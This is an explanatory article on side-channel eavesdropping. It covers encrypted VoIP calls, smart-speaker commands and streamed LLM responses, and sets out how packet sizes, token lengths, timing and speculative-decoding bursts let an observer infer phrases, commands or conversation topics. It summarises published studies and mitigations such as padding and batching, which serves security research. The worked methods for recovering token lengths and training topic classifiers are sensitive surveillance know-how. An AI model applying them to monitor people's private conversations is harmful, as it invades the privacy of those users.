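Language identification is a modest threat to privacy. Wright and colleagues conceded a year later that an observer who sees a call between Mexico City and Madrid can guess that it is in Spanish without analysing any packets. The experiment's more important implication was that if the codec's packet sizes preserve enough of the sound to distinguish Korean from Portuguese, they might also preserve enough to distinguish one sentence from another.

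### Searching a call for a phrase

The 2008 study tested this with an attacker who had no recording of the callers and had never heard anyone say the target phrase. The attacker knew the language of the call and could run the codec on other recordings to learn which packet sizes each phoneme tends to produce.

If a phrase always produced the same packet sizes, the attacker could search for it as one searches for a word in a document. But people stretch, shorten and swallow sounds. Biologists face a similar problem when they search a database for members of a protein family, whose chains of amino acids are alike but not identical. Wright and colleagues borrowed the biologists' solution, a profile hidden Markov model. It describes the phrase as a chain of positions, with three states at each:

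- The match state gives the probability of every packet size at that position. For a vowel, large packets are likely.
- The insert state allows for an extra packet, for instance because the speaker drew out the vowel.
- The delete state allows for a missing packet, because the speaker cut the sound short.

A separate state, called Random, represents all the speech before and after the phrase. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path through the states for the entire call. Wherever that path leaves Random and passes through the profile, the phrase may have been spoken.

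The model learns its probabilities from examples, and the attacker has none, so the researchers made artificial ones. For the phrase "the bike", a pronunciation dictionary gives the phonemes dh, ah, b, ay and k. The program looks these up in a library of packet sequences cut from other people's speech and joins the pieces together. Because a phoneme's sound depends on its neighbours, the program uses overlapping groups of three where it can, here (dh, ah, b) and (b, ay, k). If the library has too few examples of the first group, the program uses the pairs (dh, ah) and (ah, b) instead. It can take these pairs from recordings of "the" and "a bird", and the second group from "bicameral", even if nobody in the library says "bike". The program varies the pronunciations and samples to produce a few hundred artificial utterances, then trains the model on them.

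The program then scores each possible occurrence by comparing two explanations for the packet lengths:

score = log [ P(lengths | Profile) / P(lengths | Random) ]

The numerator is the probability of these lengths if the caller said the phrase, and the denominator is their probability in speech generally. An invented codec with three packet sizes makes the calculation easy to follow. Suppose the target consists of the sounds "a", "f" and "t", with one packet each, and the match states have these probabilities:

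| Position | 42 bytes | 62 bytes | 86 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("a") | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 ("f") | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 ("t") | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If all three sizes are equally common in other speech, any sequence of three packets has a probability of (1/3)³ = 0.037 under the Random state. Leaving aside the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and using natural logarithms, three stretches of a call would score as follows:

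| Packets observed | Probability under Profile | Probability under Random | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86, 42, 62 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336 | 0.037 | 2.2 |
| 42, 42, 62 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048 | 0.037 | 0.3 |
| 62, 86, 62 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.012 | 0.037 | −1.1 |

With a threshold of 1, the program would report only the first. A speaker who draws out the "f" might produce 86, 42, 42, 62, and the model would need an insert state to match the extra packet. If using that state multiplies the probability by 0.1, the score falls by 2.3, to −0.1, and the program misses the phrase.

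One detour matters much less in a real sentence, because three seconds of speech contain 150 packets and each good match adds to the score. Long phrases are also less likely to resemble other speech by chance. Wright and colleagues got their best results with phrases of at least three seconds and found shorter ones hard to detect reliably.

For the test, they used TIMIT, a well-known collection of recordings in which 630 Americans with various regional accents each read ten sentences. They built the library from 462 of the speakers. From the other 168, they made simulated calls by joining two copies of each person's ten sentences in random order. They searched these calls for 122 sentences and counted a reported match as correct only if it covered every word of the sentence.

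Across the sentences, recall averaged 50% and precision 51%, which the researchers summarize as an average accuracy of 50%. The study's figure of more than 90% applies only to its best sentences. For example, the program found 99% of the occurrences of "Young children should avoid exposure to contagious diseases" with no false alarms, although the sentence was not in the training recordings.

The averages of 50% and 51% also depend on a threshold chosen after seeing the results. The researchers tried many thresholds and reported the one at which recall and precision were about equal, but an attacker has to choose in advance. When the researchers set the threshold using a quarter of the sentences and applied it to the rest, recall fell to 32% and precision rose to 75%. These figures better describe a real attack, in which the attacker would miss about two out of three occurrences but could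 trust most of the detections.

Results also varied by speaker. The program found more than 63% of the target sentences for half of the speakers, but fewer than 50% for about a fifth. Adding 10% noise, which made the recordings sound like a mobile phone with poor reception, reduced both recall and precision to about 40%. When the program used formal dictionary pronunciations instead of the way people in the recordings actually spoke, both fell to 28%.

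Precision would probably be lower on real calls. Each simulated call consisted of 20 sentences that people had read aloud. Real callers run their words together, and they may talk for hours without saying the target phrase, which creates more opportunities for false matches.

### From packet sizes to a transcript

Phrase spotting is useful only to someone who knows which phrases to look for. In *Phonotactic Reconstruction of Encrypted VoIP Conversations*, White, Matthews and colleagues (2011) instead tried to transcribe whatever the callers said. Another group had looked at Skype traffic and judged this too difficult because individual phonemes seemed impossible to classify.

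The system first divides the packets into phonemes. Speex encodes part of each frame relative to earlier ones, so a frame in the middle of a steady sound needs few bits, and a change of sound often makes the size jump. A classifier uses these jumps and the time since the last boundary to guess where each phoneme begins. It found about 72% of the boundaries to within one packet, and about 85% of the boundaries it reported were real.

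In the second stage, the system labels each phoneme by combining two classifiers with a language model, a program that has learned which phonemes tend to follow one another in English. For the phrase "rock and roll", the classifiers produced something like "rock amd roil", and the language model replaced the unlikely sounds to give "and" and "roll". With 45 labels to choose from, the system got 45% of phonemes right when White and colleagues supplied the correct phoneme boundaries. That is a high score for a program that has no access to the audio, since expert human transcribers who can hear it reach at most 69%.

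The system then finds the gaps between words by looking for combinations of sounds that do not occur inside any English word. It replaces each group of phonemes with the dictionary word that sounds most similar. Swapping two related sounds adds little to the distance between words, so "bat" and "mat" are only 0.07 apart, while "father" and "mother" are 0.73 apart. A second language model uses the rest of the sentence to choose between words that sound the same, such as "ate" and "eight".

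White and colleagues judged the transcripts with METEOR, a measure from machine translation that compares a text with the correct version. If m words match, out of h words in the transcript and r in the original, then precision is P = m/h and recall is R = m/r. The score is

METEOR = (1 − penalty) × P × R / (αP + (1 − α)R)

where α is a constant that sets the relative weight of precision and recall. The penalty depends on c/m, where c is the number of unbroken runs into which the matching words fall. Matches scattered across a sentence therefore score lower than the same number of matches in a row. In machine translation, a score above 0.5 generally indicates that readers can understand the text, and a score above 0.7 that it is good and fluent.

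These are three of the five best transcripts of speakers from New England, in a test with sentences that were new to the system:

| Spoken | Reconstructed | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Change involves the displacement of form. | Codes involves the displacement of aim. | 0.57 |
| Artificial intelligence is for real. | Artificial intelligence is carry all. | 0.49 |
| Bitter unreasoning jealousy. | Bitter unreasoning dignity. | 0.47 |

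In the first and third examples, two-thirds of the words match, so P and R are both 0.67 and the fraction is 0.67 whatever the value of α. Their scores differ because of the penalty, which is about 15% for the run of four words and about 30% for the run of two. The score doesn't capture another problem with the third example. "Bitter unreasoning dignity" is grammatical English, and a reader without the original can't tell which word is wrong.

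Most transcripts were much worse than these, and only 2.3% scored above 0.5 in the test with new sentences. For two sentences that all 630 speakers had read, 91% and 98% of the transcripts passed 0.5. In those tests the system could learn from other people saying the same sentence, so they resemble phrase spotting more than transcription.

Even the 2.3% depends on the boundaries between phonemes and between words already being marked correctly. White and colleagues ran one small test without those markings, using women from a single accent group. The best transcript scored 0.27, and the top tenth averaged 0.19. An attacker would also need to know which transcripts to trust. The researchers' confidence measure was fairly informative for the two familiar sentences but worked poorly for new ones.

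The complete attack therefore recovered fragments of conversation at best. White and colleagues called the last test preliminary and suggested better methods for several stages, and language models have become much better since 2011. An attacker today could probably fill in more of the gaps, though a better model's mistakes are also more convincing.

How much other call software leaks in this way depends on its codec. All three studies used Speex and assumed that every packet contains one frame. White and colleagues left open whether their method would work with SILK, then Skype's new codec, which can vary the number of frames in a packet. Constant-bit-rate codecs, or padding all packets to the same length, would remove the size differences that these attacks use.

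### Recognising commands to a smart speaker

After hearing its wake word, a smart speaker such as the Amazon Echo sends a recording of the command to a server and plays the server's spoken reply. In *Fingerprinting Encrypted Voice Traffic on Smart Speakers with Deep Learning*, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2020) judged that the earlier phoneme attacks would not work here because the device encrypts its traffic with a block cipher, which hides small differences in length. They instead treated each command and its reply as a single trace and used website fingerprinting methods to identify which command from a list had produced it.

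In 2019, Sean Kennedy and colleagues made a first attempt to identify voice commands from encrypted traffic. They recorded 100 commands to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, ten times each. Their classifier used burst sizes, byte totals and similar features, and recognised 33.8% of the commands.

Wang and colleagues, including Kennedy, collected far more data. They built a device that played commands to a smart speaker in five synthetic voices and recorded about 3,000 exchanges a day, which gave them 1,500 traces for each of 100 commands. The 2019 method recognised 76.3% of commands when retrained on the Echo traces, so a lack of data probably explained much of its earlier weakness. CUMUL, the website attack that uses the running balance of bytes, recognised 61.4%. A combination of three neural networks recognised 92.9% of commands to the Echo, and a single network recognised 99.2% of commands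 to Google Home.

All of these results use both directions of traffic. With the replies alone, accuracy was still 86.1% on the Echo and 92.5% on Google Home. The replies-only test is more relevant to real homes, where accent and phrasing change the outgoing recording far more than five synthetic voices do. Everyone the assistant understands gets the same reply. For example, the server answers a question about where Mount Rushmore is with the same sentence in the same artificial voice every time.

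Packet sizes were essential because these devices, unlike Tor, do not use fixed-size cells. When the classifiers received only packet directions, a reply's trace amounted to a count of incoming packets, and accuracy on the Echo fell to about 24%.

Commands can be recognised even when their replies vary. Using only incoming traffic, one of the networks recognised 88% of commands with a fixed answer and 89% of those with an answer that changed over time, such as questions about the weather. It recognised only 76% of commands for which the server chose among several answers, such as a request for a barbecue joke. The groups are not quite comparable, because the network had to tell apart 45 commands in the first, 21 in the second and 34 in the third.

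Wang and colleagues also report almost perfect results in what they call an open world, where the classifier had to decide whether a command was on the attacker's list. But the background consisted of just 100 other commands, a very small sample of what people ask a smart speaker.

### Listening in from outside the home

The attacker in the 2020 study is on the home Wi-Fi network and can pick out the smart speaker's traffic by its address. Ahmed, Sabir and Das (2023), in *Spying through Your Voice Assistants*, moved the attacker outside the home, to the position of an internet provider. From there, all the devices in a household usually appear under one shared address, and nothing marks when someone speaks to the assistant.

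The attack first detects when a voice assistant has been activated. Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri each send a sudden burst of data to particular servers after hearing the wake word. Every two seconds, a small classifier checks the last four seconds of traffic for such a burst, and it was right about 99% of the time. When it finds one, a second classifier identifies the command from a minute of traffic, using only the connections that began just after the activation and those to the assistant's usual servers.

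Ahmed and colleagues recorded every command 100 times. The second classifier had the following accuracy:

| Assistant and type of command | Commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, simple commands | 100 | 80.3% |
| Alexa, third-party apps ("skills") | 100 | 82.8% |
| Alexa, streaming services | 15 | 99.4% |
| Alexa, simple commands | 50 | 87.7% |
| Google Assistant, simple commands | 50 | 92.7% |
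| Siri, simple commands | 50 | 92.8% |
| Alexa, all types, with traffic from other devices | 100 | 81.3% |

Accuracy in the last of these tests was 79.9% when the attack also had to detect the activation. The older neural-network attack did much worse on the new recordings, recognising only 46% of the 100 simple Alexa commands. It had fewer recordings per command to train on than in 2020, and it used only packet sizes and directions. The newer attack also uses the names of the servers the device contacts, which an observer can often read in unencrypted lookups, so part of its success comes from information that padding packets would not hide.

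Some of the remaining errors would matter to the person being observed. The classifier confused requests for the nearest therapist with requests for a divorce lawyer, and requests for good places for a date with requests for the nearest sperm bank. The commands in each pair get similar replies, so they produce similar traffic.

A small trial with people instead of synthetic voices gave comparable accuracy. Over five sessions, participants spoke to an Alexa device while others in the room watched television, browsed or played games. They gave 80 commands from a list of 15 that the classifier had been trained on, and 20 commands that it had not. Even with the unfamiliar commands, the attack detected the device's activation all 20 times. It correctly identified 63 of the 80 known commands and rejected 14 of the other 20 as unknown, so it was right in 77 of 100 cases.

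That accuracy depends heavily on how many of the commands are on the attacker's list. The classifier treated 79 commands as known, 73 rightly and 6 wrongly, and named 63 of them correctly, a precision of 80%. In an ordinary home, most commands would not be on the list. If only one in ten were, and the error rates stayed the same, 100 commands would produce about 8 correct identifications and 28 wrong ones, reducing precision to about 22%. This estimate is crude because it relies on only 20 unknown commands, but the classifier would have to reject unfamiliar commands much more reliably to be useful for surveillance.

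*PriVA-C* (Ahmed, Sabir and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2023 attack again on new recordings of 100 Alexa commands. The attack recognised 88.4% of them. Outgoing traffic alone gave 79% accuracy and incoming traffic alone gave 78%, so neither direction was clearly more revealing. The outgoing figure probably exaggerates the risk to real users, because the researchers played the same audio files in all 100 rounds, whereas a person says a command differently each time.

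About 65% of the commands in the 2026 recordings involved only Amazon's main voice server, but for most of the others, the combination of server addresses alone identified the command. A request for CNBC news, for example, makes the device connect to a CNBC address.

Voice fingerprinting works best when the same command gets nearly the same reply each time. *PriVA-C* mentions that Amazon has recently added an LLM to Alexa. If the model words each answer afresh, an attacker can no longer rely on a recording of one reply to match the next. In 2020, the barbecue jokes were already harder to recognise than fixed answers, even though the server chose from only five.

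## How does a streamed LLM response differ from a web page or a call on the network?

A streamed LLM response, like an internet call, arrives in many small pieces whose sizes depend on the words. Anyone can request one, as they can a web page, so an attacker can easily collect examples. But the model writes a new text each time, so no recording of one response will exactly match the next. An observer can learn something from the length of each token, the time between tokens, the number of tokens that arrive together and the length of the whole response.

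### The length of each token

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, discovered that many chatbots revealed the length of every token they sent. One of their examples is the sentence "I have an itchy rash." A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually attaches a space to the word that follows it and treats a full stop as a separate token. The sentence then has six tokens:

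| Token | I | have | an | itchy | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with the leading space | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

In ordinary English text, each character takes one byte. The server puts the token in a message with some fixed data, such as the name of the event and the number of the conversation. Suppose this wrapper and the encryption together add 100 bytes. What an observer sees depends on how the service sends the tokens:

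| Way of sending | Message sizes | Lengths the observer can work out |
|---|---|---|
| One token per message | 101, 105, 103, 106, 105, 101 | 1, 5, 3, 6, 5, 1 |
| Cumulative messages | 101, 106, 109, 115, 120, 121 | 1, 5, 3, 6, 5, 1 |
| Batches of three tokens | 109, 112 | 9, 12 |

If m₁, m₂ and so on are the message sizes and h is the fixed part, the length t of token number i in the first case is

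tᵢ = mᵢ − h

The attacker can find h by using the service and inspecting the messages, or by looking for the smallest message, which probably contains a one-character token.

A cumulative message repeats everything the model has written so far and adds the newest token. ChatGPT's website worked this way when Weiss and colleagues examined it. The sizes keep growing, but the difference between two successive messages is the length of the new token:

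tᵢ = mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁

The fixed part cancels out, so the observer needs h only for the first token. In long responses, a message eventually outgrows a packet, which makes the sizes slightly harder to read. On ChatGPT's website, a packet held at most 1,200 bytes, including a 28-byte header. A message of 1,500 bytes therefore took one full packet and a second of 1,500 − 1,172 + 28 = 356 bytes. An observer who knows this rule can recover the message's size from the two packets.

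Batching removes some information about individual token lengths. Three token lengths can add up to 9 in 28 ways and to 12 in 55 ways, so 28 × 55 = 1,540 sequences of lengths fit the two batches in the example. How much the observer learns also depends on the wrapper. If the server puts one wrapper around each batch, the sizes are 109 and 112, and the observer may not know how many tokens a batch contains. If every token has its own wrapper, the sizes are 309 and 312, and the observer can tell from the extra 200 bytes that each batch contains three tokens.

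In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 model streamed each token in its own formatting wrapper. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) reports that the server sometimes merged several tokens into one packet. Each wrapper added about 150 bytes, far more than the text itself, so packet sizes fell into clearly separate groups for one token, two tokens and so on.

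Token lengths also show how a text is organised. Even the shortest word, "a", has two characters with its space, so a one-character token is almost always punctuation, except at the start of a response. The beginning of a numbered list (a colon with a blank line, then "1" and a full stop) appears as the lengths 3, 1, 1. But the lengths seldom determine the words. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ____ and a ____", where the first gap takes a four-letter noun and the second a five-letter noun. They count at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which allows almost 800,000 sentences. To choose among them, an attacker has to know what the model is likely to write.

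Models also split words into tokens differently. In an example from *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek model splits "severability" into "sever" and "ability" (lengths 5 and 7), while OpenAI's GPT splits it into "se", "ver" and "ability" (lengths 2, 3 and 7). This is a small obstacle for an attacker because the major companies publish their tokenizers.

### The time between tokens

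Inter-token time is the interval between the arrival of successive tokens or batches. It depends on the model, the hardware, the number of other users and the network. Pouryousef and colleagues ran ten open models on their own server and found that the typical inter-token time ranged from about 19 milliseconds for the fastest model to 52 for the slowest. These are long intervals for a timing attack. Carlini and Nasr note that classical timing attacks on computers relied on differences of perhaps a microsecond, which are hard to detect over a network.

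The gaps between tokens can reveal something about the text because providers increasingly use methods that save work on easy text. If a model did the same work for each token, the gaps would reveal little beyond its speed. To detect these methods, Carlini and Nasr gave several versions of GPT-4 easy tasks, such as counting from 1 to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program that recognises prime numbers. They timed the first 100 tokens of each response. The version from June 2023 was equally fast on both. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo was about 10% faster on the easy tasks, and the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast on them. Carlini and Nasr didn't know which method OpenAI had adopted, but an attacker can record the difference without knowing.

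Timing is a noisier signal than size. A busy server or a weak Wi-Fi connection changes the gaps between messages but not the number of bytes in them. The provider may also serve the same model at different speeds. OpenAI's *Chat Completions streaming events* lists several service tiers that a developer can choose for each request, including standard and fast modes. For most of the models McDonald and Bar Or tested, classifiers given only times did much worse than those given only sizes. For Google's Gemini models, which sent many tokens at once, times were slightly more useful than sizes.

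### How many tokens arrive together

Speculative decoding is one method that saves work on easy text. It works because an LLM can check several proposed tokens in about the time it needs to generate one. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one and discards the rest. Then the small model predicts the next few tokens again.

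This is how the sentence about the rash might come about if the small model guesses three tokens at a time:

| Step | Guesses of the small model | Tokens the large model sends | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I / have / an | I / have / an | 3 |
| 2 | allergic / reaction / . | itchy | 1 |
| 3 | rash / on / my | rash / . | 2 |

The group sizes are 3, 1 and 2, which shows that the sentence began predictably and that the fourth token was unexpected. From a long series of such numbers, an observer can profile how predictable the text was, even without knowing the length of any token. Predictable here means easy for that system's method to guess. Some systems have no small model and instead look for similar passages in a database or earlier in the response, so different parts of the text are easy to guess.

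The group sizes can appear in the packets in two ways, and DeepSeek's services used both when *NETECHO* examined them. DeepSeek's models can predict several tokens in one step, which has a similar effect to speculative decoding. The company's website sent each token in its own packet, and a pause followed each quick group of packets. Its API, which other programs use to access the model, put the whole group into one packet with about 264 bytes of formatting per token. An 804-byte packet therefore contained three tokens and 804 − 3 × 264 = 12 characters of text. In the paper's example, an observer of either service would obtain the same group sizes of 1, 3, 2 and 1.

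Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested how well packet sizes reflect these groups. In a sample response, the correlation between packet size and number of tokens was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. They then sent each of 50 medical questions twice to a model with little randomness in its answers, and compared the sequences of group sizes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for sequences with the same proportions. Two responses to the same question scored between 0.9 and 1, and responses to different questions between 0.4 and 0.8.

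The size of a token group doesn't always reflect how predictable the text is. *NETECHO* found that 98% of the packets from OpenAI's API contained exactly two tokens, so the group sizes revealed practically nothing about the conversation. Batches of a constant size only remove detail, whereas groups that result from guessing add a signal of their own. McDonald and Bar Or estimated one token per TLS record for OpenAI's models. Both figures can be right, since a packet may contain two records.

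### The length of the whole response

Some applications do not stream, and deliver the complete response at once. An observer can still measure its size and how long it took. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, use the fact that an LLM needs roughly the same time for each token, so the total time T grows in proportion to the number of tokens n:

T ∝ n

They applied this to translation. Tokenizers are trained mostly on English and a few other common languages, and they split text in other languages into shorter tokens. A text in a rarer language can need up to 13 times as many tokens as the same text in English. The researchers therefore calculated bytes per token. Suppose two translations are both 120 bytes long, but one has 30 tokens (four bytes per token) and the other has 60 (two bytes per token). At 20 milliseconds per token, the first takes 0.6 seconds and the second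 1.2 seconds, so an observer who measures size and time can tell that the languages differ. The ratio of the translation's size to the original's is a further clue.

Length can also reveal a decision. If an application asks an LLM to label a review positive or negative and explain why, the model may regularly write longer explanations for one label. In both cases, the attacker has to know what the application does. In an open-ended chat, responses on many subjects have the same length, so length alone is a weak signal. For example, when Pouryousef and colleagues used only the amount of data in the response, their classifier correctly identified which of six kinds of request had been made 37% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing.

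### Pages, calls and responses compared

| | Web page | Internet call | LLM response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the trace | The page's files and the order in which the browser fetches them | The sounds and the codec | The text the model happens to write, its tokenizer and the service's message format |
| What varies between repetitions | Advertisements, updated content, network conditions | The speaker's voice, accent and speed, background noise | The text itself, server load, network conditions |
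| Is timing informative? | A little; CUMUL and the 2018 neural networks did well without it | Hardly, as packets usually leave every 20 milliseconds | Yes, but it is noisy |
| Number of distinct sizes | Many, but Tor's cells all have the same size | 9 to 21 in the studies of Speex | One for each token length, usually fewer than 20 in English; more with batches or cumulative messages |
| Classes | Sites or pages | Languages, phrases or phonemes | Topics, questions, languages or models |

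The most important difference, shown in the second row, is how much the content varies from one time to the next. A web page is largely the same each time it loads, so an attacker's recording nearly matches what the victim's browser will receive. A caller may lengthen or drop sounds, but a given phrase still has a known sequence of them. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is. Two people who ask the same question can therefore receive responses that differ in wording, order and length. The classifier has to learn what responses to a question or on a topic tend to have in common.

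How much the randomness matters depends on what the attacker wants to know. McDonald and Bar Or varied the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect on topic recognition. Wei and colleagues tried to identify the exact question from a list of 50. With one form of speculative decoding, their accuracy fell from 91.6% at a temperature of 0.3 to 61.2% at 1.0, though with another it stayed above 99%. The studies used different models and signals, so the comparison is rough. But it makes sense that exact matching suffers more, because it depends on the model giving similar responses to the same question, while a topic classifier has learned from many different responses.

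### What makes the attacker's task easier

An attacker can produce as many labelled examples as they can pay for. They can, for example, ask a chatbot thousands of questions about divorce. Wright and colleagues, by contrast, had to piece together artificial examples for their phrase search.

An attacker who uses token lengths doesn't need to record traffic for training, because they can calculate the lengths from the text of a response with the public tokenizer. Weiss and colleagues took their training texts from UltraChat, a public collection of 1.5 million dialogues generated with GPT-4 Turbo. They used the first response from each of the 570,000 dialogues about general questions, except for 20,000 that they set aside for validation and testing.

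Chatbots also have a recognisable style. Weiss and colleagues observed that they repeat certain phrases and often begin with a formula such as "Here are some common mindfulness practices for managing stress". Openings were distinctive enough that the researchers trained one model for the first sentence of a response and another for all later sentences. This regularity partly makes up for the randomness of the text. While callers' voices differ, a chatbot writes to all its users in much the same style, so the responses an attacker collects are a fair guide to what the victim receives.

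### What makes it harder

Conversations have no complete list of topics. An attacker identifying web pages can choose real pages with fixed addresses, and the studies of smart speakers used lists of commands. In a chat, a question about an inherited house may concern tax, family conflict, home repairs or all three. An attacker can avoid this problem by looking for a single narrow subject, as McDonald and Bar Or did.

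A response also depends on what the user and the model wrote earlier. "And what about children?" leads to one answer after a question about vaccines and another after a question about divorce. An attacker cannot record every possible history, but a longer conversation gives them more traffic. Carlini and Nasr simulated conversations with open models about either medicine or programming, and their attack became considerably more accurate as the conversation went on. This was an easy test because the attack only had to choose between two topics. McDonald and Bar Or examined only single questions, though they expect longer conversations to reveal more.

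Recordings can also become outdated without any visible change to the service. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers to tell responses apart by their timing, then repeated the attack over a month. Accuracy stayed high for two Claude models and declined gradually for GPT-4 Turbo. For GPT-3.5 it stayed high for weeks, then suddenly fell to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. A website attacker's recordings also become outdated when a page changes, but the attacker can see the change by visiting the page.

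### How the major services stream in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both send streamed text as a series of small events, each containing a new piece of the response, and the pieces vary in size. In one sample response in Anthropic's current developer guide, *Streaming messages*, the text arrives almost token by token, with " check", " the" and " weather" in separate events. In another, a single event contains " the current weather in New York City for you". Anthropic's streams can also include any number of "ping" events, which contain no text and which an observer has to recognise and remove.

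According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, events that contain new pieces of text have an extra field of random characters to hide the text's size. The field is on by default, but developers can switch it off to save bandwidth. OpenAI's *Streaming events* shows that the server also sends the complete text again at the end. Unless something else disguises that last event, its size should still reveal the response's approximate length. The event formats in Anthropic's guide include no padding field.

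Batch sizes have differed widely between providers. In 2025, McDonald and Bar Or estimated 4.4 tokens per message for Alibaba's models, 6 for Claude 3 Haiku, about 18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. They suspected that providers batched tokens to reduce the number of messages and screen updates, not to protect privacy. *NETECHO*, also from 2025, reported that the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent packets of several thousand bytes, with batching and padding combined, while their APIs sent much smaller ones.

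Many companies build chatbots on another company's API, and their users may not benefit from that provider's precautions. *NETECHO* found that common software for such chatbots unpacks the text and passes it on to the user one token at a time. An observer near the user then sees the length of each token, even if the provider sent the tokens in batches.

Many newer models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's API lets a developer choose to receive a summary of this reasoning, occasional progress updates or no reasoning text. OpenAI's API also streams summaries. The sizes of the summary messages reflect the summary's wording, and the summary may differ greatly in length from the reasoning itself. If the developer chooses to receive no reasoning text, the observer can't get token lengths from it, but the pause before the answer still roughly indicates how long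 the model reasoned.

Reasoning and tool use also make the stream less regular. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, text may alternate between large chunks and single tokens because the system processes it in batches. When a current Claude model uses a tool, such as a weather service, the server waits until each piece of input for the tool is complete, then sends it in several parts. This causes a pause followed by a burst, similar to the pattern speculative decoding produces, but here the pattern doesn't depend on how predictable the text was.

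## Can a classifier tell what an LLM conversation is about?

Classifiers have picked out conversations about a chosen subject, recognised individual questions, and identified the language of a response or the kind of task a user had set. Their scores range from nearly perfect to little better than guessing, depending partly on the service and partly on the test. A test is much easier if the classifier was trained on the victim's exact question than if the question is new.

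### A hundred ways to ask about money laundering

Whisper Leak, the experiment that covered the most commercial models, tested whether a classifier could detect a single subject, the legality of money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or used an LLM to write 100 questions about it, from "Is money laundering illegal?" to "Are there laws that prevent the disguise of illicit funds?" They repeatedly asked 28 models these questions, with the Quora questions as background.

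Providers sometimes reuse stored work when a question is repeated, which can change the timing of the answer. To prevent this, the researchers randomly inserted extra spaces so that no two requests were identical, and did the same to the Quora questions. They also mixed targets and background in random order, so that a slow hour on the server would affect both. They set the temperature to 1.0 to keep the answers varied.

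They ran five trials for each model, training new classifiers each time. Each trial held out a different random set of 20 wordings for testing, and the published score is the median of the five. An attacker would also need to train separately for each service. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised AI software on company computers, lists this among the drawbacks of traffic analysis, along with needing a recording point on the network path and getting only a probability as the result.

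### Three classifiers and their older relatives

All three of McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers closely resemble ones used in the web and voice attacks. LightGBM builds up to 5,000 decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The random forest in Hayes and Danezis's *k-fingerprinting* also combined many trees, but built them independently. Hayes and Danezis chose which statistics to give their trees, whereas LightGBM received the plain list of record sizes and time gaps, cut or padded to a fixed length.

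The second classifier is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes the records in order and updates a summary of them as it goes. The hidden Markov model in the phrase-spotting attack also processed a call packet by packet, but Wright and colleagues designed its states to match one phrase. An LSTM learns from the training traces what to keep in its summary. The version in Whisper Leak processes each trace both forwards and backwards, then gives more weight to the most informative parts.

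The third classifier adapts DistilBERT, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text. To turn a trace into something like a sentence, the researchers sorted the record sizes into 50 bins with roughly equal numbers of records and gave each bin its own invented word. Records of 95, 97 and 101 bytes might become "size-12, size-12, size-14". They did the same with the times. Language identification in calls had also improved when Wright and colleagues merged packet sizes into groups. When the DistilBERT classifier uses both sizes and times, it takes only the first 255 of each. For a service that sends one token per record, that covers roughly the first 200 words of the answer.

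The three classifiers performed about equally well when averaged over the 28 models. With both sizes and times as input, the mean AUPRC was 90.7% for DistilBERT, 90.4% for the LSTM and 89.9% for LightGBM. But their scores could differ widely on individual models. On Llama 4 Scout, hosted by Groq, DistilBERT scored 97.6% and the LSTM 68.5%. On Amazon's Nova Pro, the LSTM scored 77.5% and DistilBERT 46.2%.

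### Sizes and times across 28 models

The published "best" score for each model is the highest of nine results, from three classifiers that each used sizes, times or both. Choosing the winner after the test makes these scores slightly optimistic. In the following selection, the columns for sizes and times also give the best of the three classifiers:

| Model and service | Sizes only | Times only | Best overall |
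|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 74.9% | 57.6% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE (Microsoft) | 72.5% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

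Classifiers that used only times did better than those that used only sizes on only four models, the three Gemini models and Phi-3.5, and no times-only classifier scored above 85.4%. Even those scores don't measure timing alone, because a list of the gaps between records also shows how many records the response contained, and the classifiers could use that length.

Packet sizes and the gaps between packets complement each other most clearly for Claude 3 Haiku, where either signal alone gave about 80% and the two together gave 91.2%. This is probably because Claude 3 merged tokens into shared packets, as Carlini and Nasr observed, so the gaps could be interpreted only by using packet size to estimate how many tokens each packet held.

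The same model can leak different amounts on different services. GPT-4.1 mini scored 98.0% on OpenAI's own service and 89.7% on Microsoft's, and GPT-4o mini shows a similar drop. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that the models with low scores may differ in architecture or send more tokens per message. The second explanation fits Gemini, which sent tokens in large batches, but the researchers estimated that Nova Pro and Phi-3.5 sent one token at a time, so the lower scores of those two remain unexplained.

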